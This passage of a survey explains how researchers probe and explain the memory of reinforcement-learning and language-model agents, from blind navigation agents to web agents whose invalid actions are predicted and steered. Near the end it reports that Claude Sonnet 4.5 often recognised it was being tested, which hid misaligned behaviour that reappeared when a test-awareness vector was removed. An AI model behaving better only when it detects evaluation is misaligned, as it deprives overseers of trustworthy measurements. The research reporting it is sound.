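To test whether the memory also contained something like a map, the researchers gave an agent's final recurrent state to a second agent for the same journey. The second agent took shortcuts past the first agent's detours and reached an efficiency of 85.0%, and it did equally well on the return journey. Second agents that started with an empty memory scored about 13 points lower, so the transferred memory accounts for roughly 13 of the 22 points of improvement.

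Another network could draw a rough floor plan from the final recurrent state. These plans overlapped with the true plans by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for plans drawn from an untrained network's memory. Overlap is the area marked as free floor in both plans, divided by the area marked as free floor in at least one.

The researchers trained both the second agent and the map-drawing network to use these memories. The results therefore show what the memory contains, but not how the original agent uses it to choose a turn. Wijmans and colleagues say they don't have a complete mechanistic account of how the agent builds its map or what else it stores. The memory also isn't a full record of the episode, since the agent's past positions are harder to recover from it if they were on a detour.

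Giving agents a depth camera did not make their memories easier to interpret. The researchers found no conclusive evidence that these agents form maps like those of the blind agents. They suspect that agents with a camera can rely on simpler strategies, while the blind agents' task is hard enough to make a map useful. Hidden variables may therefore sometimes lead a network to form a representation that people can recognise.

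The blind agents also show that a hidden variable can end up in the weights. An agent trained in a single house with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest paths and stopped following walls. It succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one.

### Remembering a key or a ball

Joseph Bloom's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* studies a much smaller memory task. The agent starts next to a key or a ball, walks down a corridor, and must go to the matching object at the end. Only the starting object and the arrangement of the two targets vary, so there are four possible layouts. Bloom trained a three-layer transformer called MemoryDT to imitate an agent that had learned this task.

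MemoryDT is a transformer whose input covers about nine steps of the episode, so it can look up the first observation at later steps. This leaves much less to explain about how the network holds and protects the cue, at least in an episode this short. Bloom traced the cue by swapping the key for a ball in the first observation and checking which activations changed the final choice. The information moved directly from the position of the first observation to the position where the network makes its decision.

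In one of the four layouts, MemoryDT turns around to look at the starting object again before it chooses, though it doesn't seem to need to. The network also receives a target reward as input. When Bloom set this to zero, which conditions the network to imitate a failing agent, it turned towards the wrong object 88% of the time in the same layout. It could hardly do that so reliably without information about the starting object.

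A second post, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, identifies a direction in the network's activations that separates keys from balls wherever the starting object can appear in view. If the network uses this direction, adding two balls in such places should cancel out a real key. Adding these decoys usually changed the preference for left or right by 80% to 90% as much as swapping the object did. Editing the direction had similar effects, but with one arrangement of targets, reversing it didn't reverse the choice, even though it should have.

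The post does not identify which circuits use the direction to choose a turn. The correct turn depends on both the remembered object and the visible targets, and nobody has worked out how the network combines them. This gap would remain even if the starting object stayed in view, so memory isn't the reason for this part of the difficulty.

### Replacing an old cue

When a later cue replaces an earlier one, an agent has to update its memory as well as retain it. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, January 2026) tested this with the Endless T-Maze, a series of corridors that each begin with a new sign. The agent has to make every turn correctly. The table shows success rates for corridors with random lengths of up to 10 squares.

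| Type of memory | 1 corridor | 3 corridors | 10 corridors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Fast and Forgetful Memory (traces that fade over time) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Stable Hadamard Memory (a matrix with adjustable entries) | 91% | 6% | 0% |
| GTrXL (a transformer) | 57% | 16% | 1% |

More corridors mean more chances to fail, but a network that gets 91% of single corridors right should still complete three of them about 75% of the time, so the drop to 6% must have another cause. The researchers credit the LSTM's success to its forget gate, which learns how much old content to keep. A recurrent network without gates did much worse. With corridors of constant length, the fading traces also worked well, with success rates between 73% and 100%.

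Retention isn't always easier than rewriting, though. In a simple task where the agent had to find one coloured cube and had nothing to rewrite, the LSTM solved only 52% of episodes, while agents with the other three kinds of memory solved all of them. Every agent scored zero on harder versions with three cubes that sometimes teleport.

When a new cue replaces an old one, the explanation has to include what erases the old cue. But once the old cue is gone, the explanation of the next turn only has to go back to the latest sign. For example, the agent that the same group introduced in October combines an LSTM with ten memory slots. Shchendrigin and colleagues could read a new cue from the slots with an accuracy of 0.52, about chance, before the agent stored it, and 0.99 after a single write. Explicit slots also give researchers an obvious place to look.

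Some networks may have no learned mechanism for holding a cue. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026) reports that agents can solve partly observed tasks with recurrent layers whose weights stay at their starting values, as long as other layers are trained to use what the recurrent layers happen to preserve. In the blind-navigation experiments, however, the memories of untrained networks were no more useful than empty ones, so this approach may not work for every task. To explain such an agent, you would have to find out what its fixed recurrent layers preserve, and there is no reason to expect the answer to be simple.

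### Four agents compared

The table compares four agents according to whether they observe the full state and how large that state is.

| | Small state | Large state |
|---|---|---|
| **Fully observed** | The feedforward maze network: at most 625 positions in a maze. Researchers have found channels that track the cheese, but can't explain how the network finds a route. | Leela Chess Zero: up to 237 bits for the pieces alone. There is evidence that it looks ahead, but no full explanation of how it chooses a move. |
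| **Partly observed** | The Tracker network: four modes, each visible for only one step. A machine with 10 states and 4 symbols gives the correct action at every step. | The blind navigation agents: the layout of a whole house. Their memory contains rough maps, but nobody knows how they build or use them. |

(The chess figure allows each of the 64 squares to be empty or to hold any of 12 kinds of piece. Many of these arrangements are impossible, so the true number is smaller.)

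The Tracker network has the most complete explanation of the four, even though it has to remember a hidden variable. The explanation describes the machine but not how the weights implement it. The maze network has no memory to explain, but its explanation is less complete.

A large state doesn't always prevent an explanation either. The Freeway network always moves up, so a one-state machine explains its every action, regardless of how much traffic there is.

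## Language-model agents, which keep a full record of a world they see in part

Most of the agents described so far are small networks trained for one task. A language-model agent is a large language model inside a program that carries out its actions. At each step, the program gives the model a text containing the task and what has happened so far. The model writes a reply that includes an action, and the program carries out the action and adds the result to the text. This text is called the transcript. The context window is the most text the model can read at once.

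A board game can give an agent both a complete view of the world and a compact Markov state. A language-model agent with a full transcript has a Markov summary, since the transcript is the whole history, but that summary is far from compact. The agent also usually sees only part of the world.

### No memory behind the text

A transcript, like the grid of hits and misses in Battleship, can be Markov without determining the state of the world. An agent shopping on a website can't see the stock in the warehouse or know what a button does until it clicks, so it can form at most a belief about the state from its transcript.

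A transformer does store something between steps. For each token it has read, every layer computes a key and a value, which are lists of numbers that later positions use to find and retrieve information. Programs usually save these to avoid recomputing them. In the standard design, a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so its keys and values stay the same as the text grows. They depend only on the text and the weights, so if you deleted them and ran the model on the same transcript again, you would get the same numbers, apart from rounding errors. By contrast, a Sokoban network that lost its recurrent state would have only the current board to work from and might form a different plan.

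Language models usually sample each token from a probability distribution, but the chosen token goes into the transcript, so later steps don't depend on an unrecorded choice. Everything stored therefore has a known origin, which is a large part of what the closure test requires.

The difficulty is the size of the input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a transcript of 10,000 tokens takes up to 166,000 bits, compared with about 25 for a small Sokoban board. Real text is predictable and would compress to far less. Like any full history, the transcript also keeps growing.

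A model can sometimes compute a compact state from a long record. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which a transformer learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. The transformer received only lists of earlier moves, but it developed an internal representation of the board that affected its predictions. The moves in Othello determine the state of the board, whereas a record of visits to web pages doesn't determine the state of the website.

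### Dropping or summarising old text

Context windows are limited and long inputs are expensive, so many programs shorten the transcript. If a program keeps only the last three steps and the current page, two different histories can give the model the same input from the fifth step on, so the input may no longer be Markov. But a single decision is easier to explain, because anything older can affect it only through the current page or the three remaining steps.

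An exception occurs when the program deletes old text but keeps keys and values that the model computed while that text was visible. These can carry traces of the deleted text, which gives the model a memory that nobody can reconstruct from the current prompt.

Another option is to have the model write notes and pass those on. The notes work like a recurrent state made of words. A person can read them, but they can be wrong or leave out something important, and a complete explanation has to include how the model produced each note.

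*MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these arrangements on a very simple task. The agent has to identify a handwritten digit, or two digits side by side, through a small window that it moves around the picture. The picture of one digit is 224 pixels wide and the window is 64. The agent can take up to 36 steps for one digit and 78 for two, which is enough to cover the whole picture. The table shows how often models named the digits correctly, first for one digit and then for two.

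| Model | Whole picture | Glimpses, all kept | Same glimpses joined into one picture afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 98%, 97% | 65%, 22% | 74%, 41% |
| Claude-5-Fable | 95%, 89% | 47%, 15% | 74%, 42% |
| Claude-5-Opus | 93%, 91% | 43%, 13% | 63%, 36% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 88%, 82% | 37%, 1% | 49%, 1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, extra-high reasoning effort | 92%, 79% | 56%, 29% | 68%, 59% |

The agents in the middle column had every past glimpse available, so lost context can't explain their failures. Some stopped too early. Gemini-3.7-Flash, for example, answered after about five steps on average when there was one digit. But nearly every result improves in the last column, where a program puts the same glimpses in their proper places, so the models evidently also had trouble combining what they had seen.

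The effect was even larger when the agents took notes and saw only the current glimpse, because they explored more. On two-digit pictures, Claude-5-Opus uncovered 80.5% of the pen strokes but gave the right answer only 13% of the time. When it received the same glimpses as one picture, it was right 67% of the time, mostly because the record was in a compact form.

Dropping old glimpses had mixed effects. With written notes, Gemini-3.7-Flash identified two digits 23% of the time when it could also look back at every glimpse and 6% when it couldn't. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview did slightly better without the old glimpses (20%) than with them (16%). Wrong notes tended to persist. Toh and colleagues examined 39 failures in which Gemini-3.7-Flash had noted two digits. In 17 of them it had recorded a wrong digit along the way, and in 15 of those 17 it kept the mistake in its final answer.

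Letting a model write and run code can fix some of this. With those tools, Gemini-3.7-Flash wrote programs unprompted to join the glimpses, explored for longer, and reached 88% on one digit and 63% on two. GPT-5.6-Terra didn't improve with the same tools. These results are for models from mid-2026, and later ones may do better.

### Actions that are not on the page

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic agent, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, carried out tasks on live websites. At each step, the model received a simplified version of the page and a list of possible actions, and had to choose one. After the first step, the prompt also included up to three of its previous steps.

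The researchers call an action hallucinated if it isn't on the list. For example, when the model had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's website, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list, although it could have clicked "Shop". Over 300 episodes, 32.6% of the model's 2,071 actions were hallucinated.

The complete list was in the prompt every time, so hidden variables don't explain this mistake. A few lines of code could have caught every invalid choice. The model often seems to settle on a plausible strategy and then name the element the strategy needs. When Aghzal and colleagues translated the activations of its later layers into words, hallucinated actions usually came out as "Search", "Enter", "Find" or "Explore".

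A probe could predict a hallucination before the model had written anything. Its AUC was 0.80, so it scored a random hallucinated action higher than a random valid one 80% of the time. The researchers then tried to correct the actions by steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations, or by strengthening and weakening parts of the network. They took the steering vector from a probe at layer 17, at the point where the model starts to specify a page element.

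| Intervention | Hallucinated actions fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Same steering, with the actions in a numbered list instead of JSON | 58.1% | 7.0% |
| Layer 22 attention tripled, feedforward output of layers 22–24 halved | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| Ten influential attention heads tripled, feedforward output of three layers halved | 4.4% | 3.5% |

If the first row held for all actions, steering would reduce the hallucination rate from 32.6% to about 9.5%. But the percentages match 35 of 41 hallucinated actions and 9 of 129 valid ones, so the test was probably small. "Fixed" means only that the new action was on the list, but it might still have been useless for the task. The drop in the second row suggests the vector partly depends on the format of the list.

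The 8.9% in the third row is the best result from many attempts to find the responsible components. Amplifying single components could also cause hallucinations, but of a different kind. Multiplying one feedforward layer by ten made the model write meaningless strings of letters and digits instead of naming a plausible search box. Aghzal and colleagues can therefore predict the decision and often change it, but they can't explain how the network makes it.

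### How much of the difficulty comes from history

Aghzal and colleagues argue that standard methods rely on three assumptions that fail for agents. The first is localisability, which means that a few components and input positions within one step account for a behaviour. The second is stationarity, which means that steps and runs stay similar enough to compare. The third is temporal locality, which means that the network represents a decision at the moment it appears in the output. History causes only some of these failures.

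The researchers added noise to the model's representation of the action list to test whether its valid choices depended on the list. In half of the valid steps, the model had already used the same element at an earlier step, so it could recover its choice from the record of its own actions. Corrupting the list did not change the decision in these steps, and someone who looked only at them might conclude that the list was irrelevant. This problem comes from the history, because a transcript often contains the same fact in several places. An experiment has to corrupt every copy to show that the fact matters.

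In cases where the model wrote "Search", noise in the list lowered the probability of that word to 0.33, while noise in the task description left it at 0.67. The list clearly mattered, but the result doesn't show which of its many entries, or which combination of them, led to the choice.

A language-model agent's computation can be spread over many components even when the agent sees its entire world. Arghal and colleagues studied such an agent and found that copying activations from one run to another changed its actions only when they copied them in all layers at once. This weakens the case for attributing the spread to history.

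To get matched pairs of valid and hallucinated actions, Aghzal and colleagues removed the model's chosen action from the list and ran the model again. The model hallucinated in only 38% of these cases. One step later, it chose the same action in the original and altered runs only 28% of the time, and the pages reached in the two runs had about half their words in common.

The two prompts then contained different past steps, a problem caused by keeping a history. But an agent without memory would also diverge, because a different click leads to a different page, just as a different push in Sokoban leads to a different board. Sokoban's advantage is that researchers can set up any board and change one square at a time, which they can't do with someone else's live website.

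Aghzal and colleagues suggest that earlier steps may contribute to the decision that the probe detects before the model writes. The decision could also come entirely from the current page and action list, which are in the same prompt. Testing the probe separately on first steps, where there is no history, would help to distinguish these explanations.

They also tried a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a large set of features, few of which are active at once. The features that best separated hallucinated from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words. The researchers attribute this to the autoencoder's training on ordinary text rather than agents' transcripts.

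### Finding the step where an agent goes wrong

Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, looked for signs of success and failure at each step of an episode. In one example, an agent has to find a roll of paper and put it next to the toilet. It searches the shelves, which is sensible because the roll's location is hidden, but then decides that the roll is in a drawer that doesn't exist.

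They fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B for two text-based worlds, ScienceWorld (simple science experiments) and ALFWorld (household tasks). To judge a step, they let the agent continue from it several times and averaged the final rewards. They labelled the step a success or a failure using a statistical procedure that limits each kind of labelling error to 10%. They then trained probes to predict the label from the model's activations.

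The probes were right 83% to 100% of the time on familiar kinds of ScienceWorld task and 60% to 95% of the time in ALFWorld. All the ALFWorld figures are multiples of 5%, which suggests only about 20 test cases per step. In ScienceWorld, accuracy was already 100% at step 2, although the agent's first reply is always "OK". The probes may therefore be detecting which tasks are difficult as well as which actions are good.

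Kaur and colleagues trained a separate probe for each step and layer, so their results don't show that the same direction in the activations represents success at both step 3 and step 9. An explanation of the whole episode would need to show this. Steering the agent once, at step 3, improved its accuracy by 1.1%, compared with 2.8% to 6.8% for three other methods.

### A language model that sees the whole grid

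Arghal and colleagues gave their agent, GPT-OSS-20B, a full text map of a maze, with one token per square, to avoid hidden variables. The agent moved one square at a time through grids 7 to 15 squares wide. The team chose full observability because it removes the need for memory, beliefs and exploration, and makes the best moves easy to calculate. Language-model agents, including some of the strongest, had also done badly when they saw only part of a grid, and often retraced their steps.

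The researchers could recover only a rough map from the activations. A small network used as a probe identified about 70% to 75% of the squares, and on the grids where it did best, a linear probe identified only 39%. The decoded positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average, but many walls were missing. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% would have been right on the decoded map. This suggests that an inaccurate internal map causes many of the mistakes, although some of these moves must fit the decoded map by coincidence.

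The model also writes out its reasoning before each move, which adds a stage that the small maze network doesn't have. After the reasoning, the decoded map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, but a probe could predict the next move 66% of the time, up from 42%. An explanation from observation to action has to include this text and how the model uses it.

### Small agents or realistic ones

Researchers disagree about which agents to work on. One approach is to start with small agents in fully observed worlds, where a thorough explanation is possible. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that their account of the Sokoban network comes from its weights and so applies to every input, whereas the most detailed explanations of language models hold only for the prompt studied. They also argue that the algorithms explained so far in language models are mostly simpler than the one in the Sokoban network,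 though the models are far more complex.

In fully observed tasks, researchers can also notice more easily when a network relies on the past unnecessarily, but they rarely know how much an agent on a live website should remember.

The opposing view is that small cases leave out the main difficulties. Aghzal and colleagues note that most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and that few have improved performance. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning, and that multi-turn conversations and tool use make the algorithms much more complicated. DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda argues for working on today's models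 with tasks that give measurable results.

The team's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests had dropped to 0%, partly because it often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model. Google DeepMind still regards full reverse-engineering as one of several approaches that might work, and doesn't call for it to stop.

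The two sides have partly different goals. The steering results show that partial understanding can be enough to detect or prevent a particular failure, so it makes sense to pursue that goal with the agents people use. The other goal is to explain every step of an episode, and work on realistic agents hasn't yet produced such an explanation. The web study suggests that researchers would have trouble recognising a correct one, because nothing in its data indicated which input the agent had relied on for a given decision.

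Aghzal and colleagues call for benchmarks that specify an environment, a set of episodes, and the true cause of each failure. Small tasks with a known hidden variable would be a good place to start. Researchers could then lengthen the transcript, hide more of the world, or replace the network with a language model, and see which change makes their explanation methods fail.
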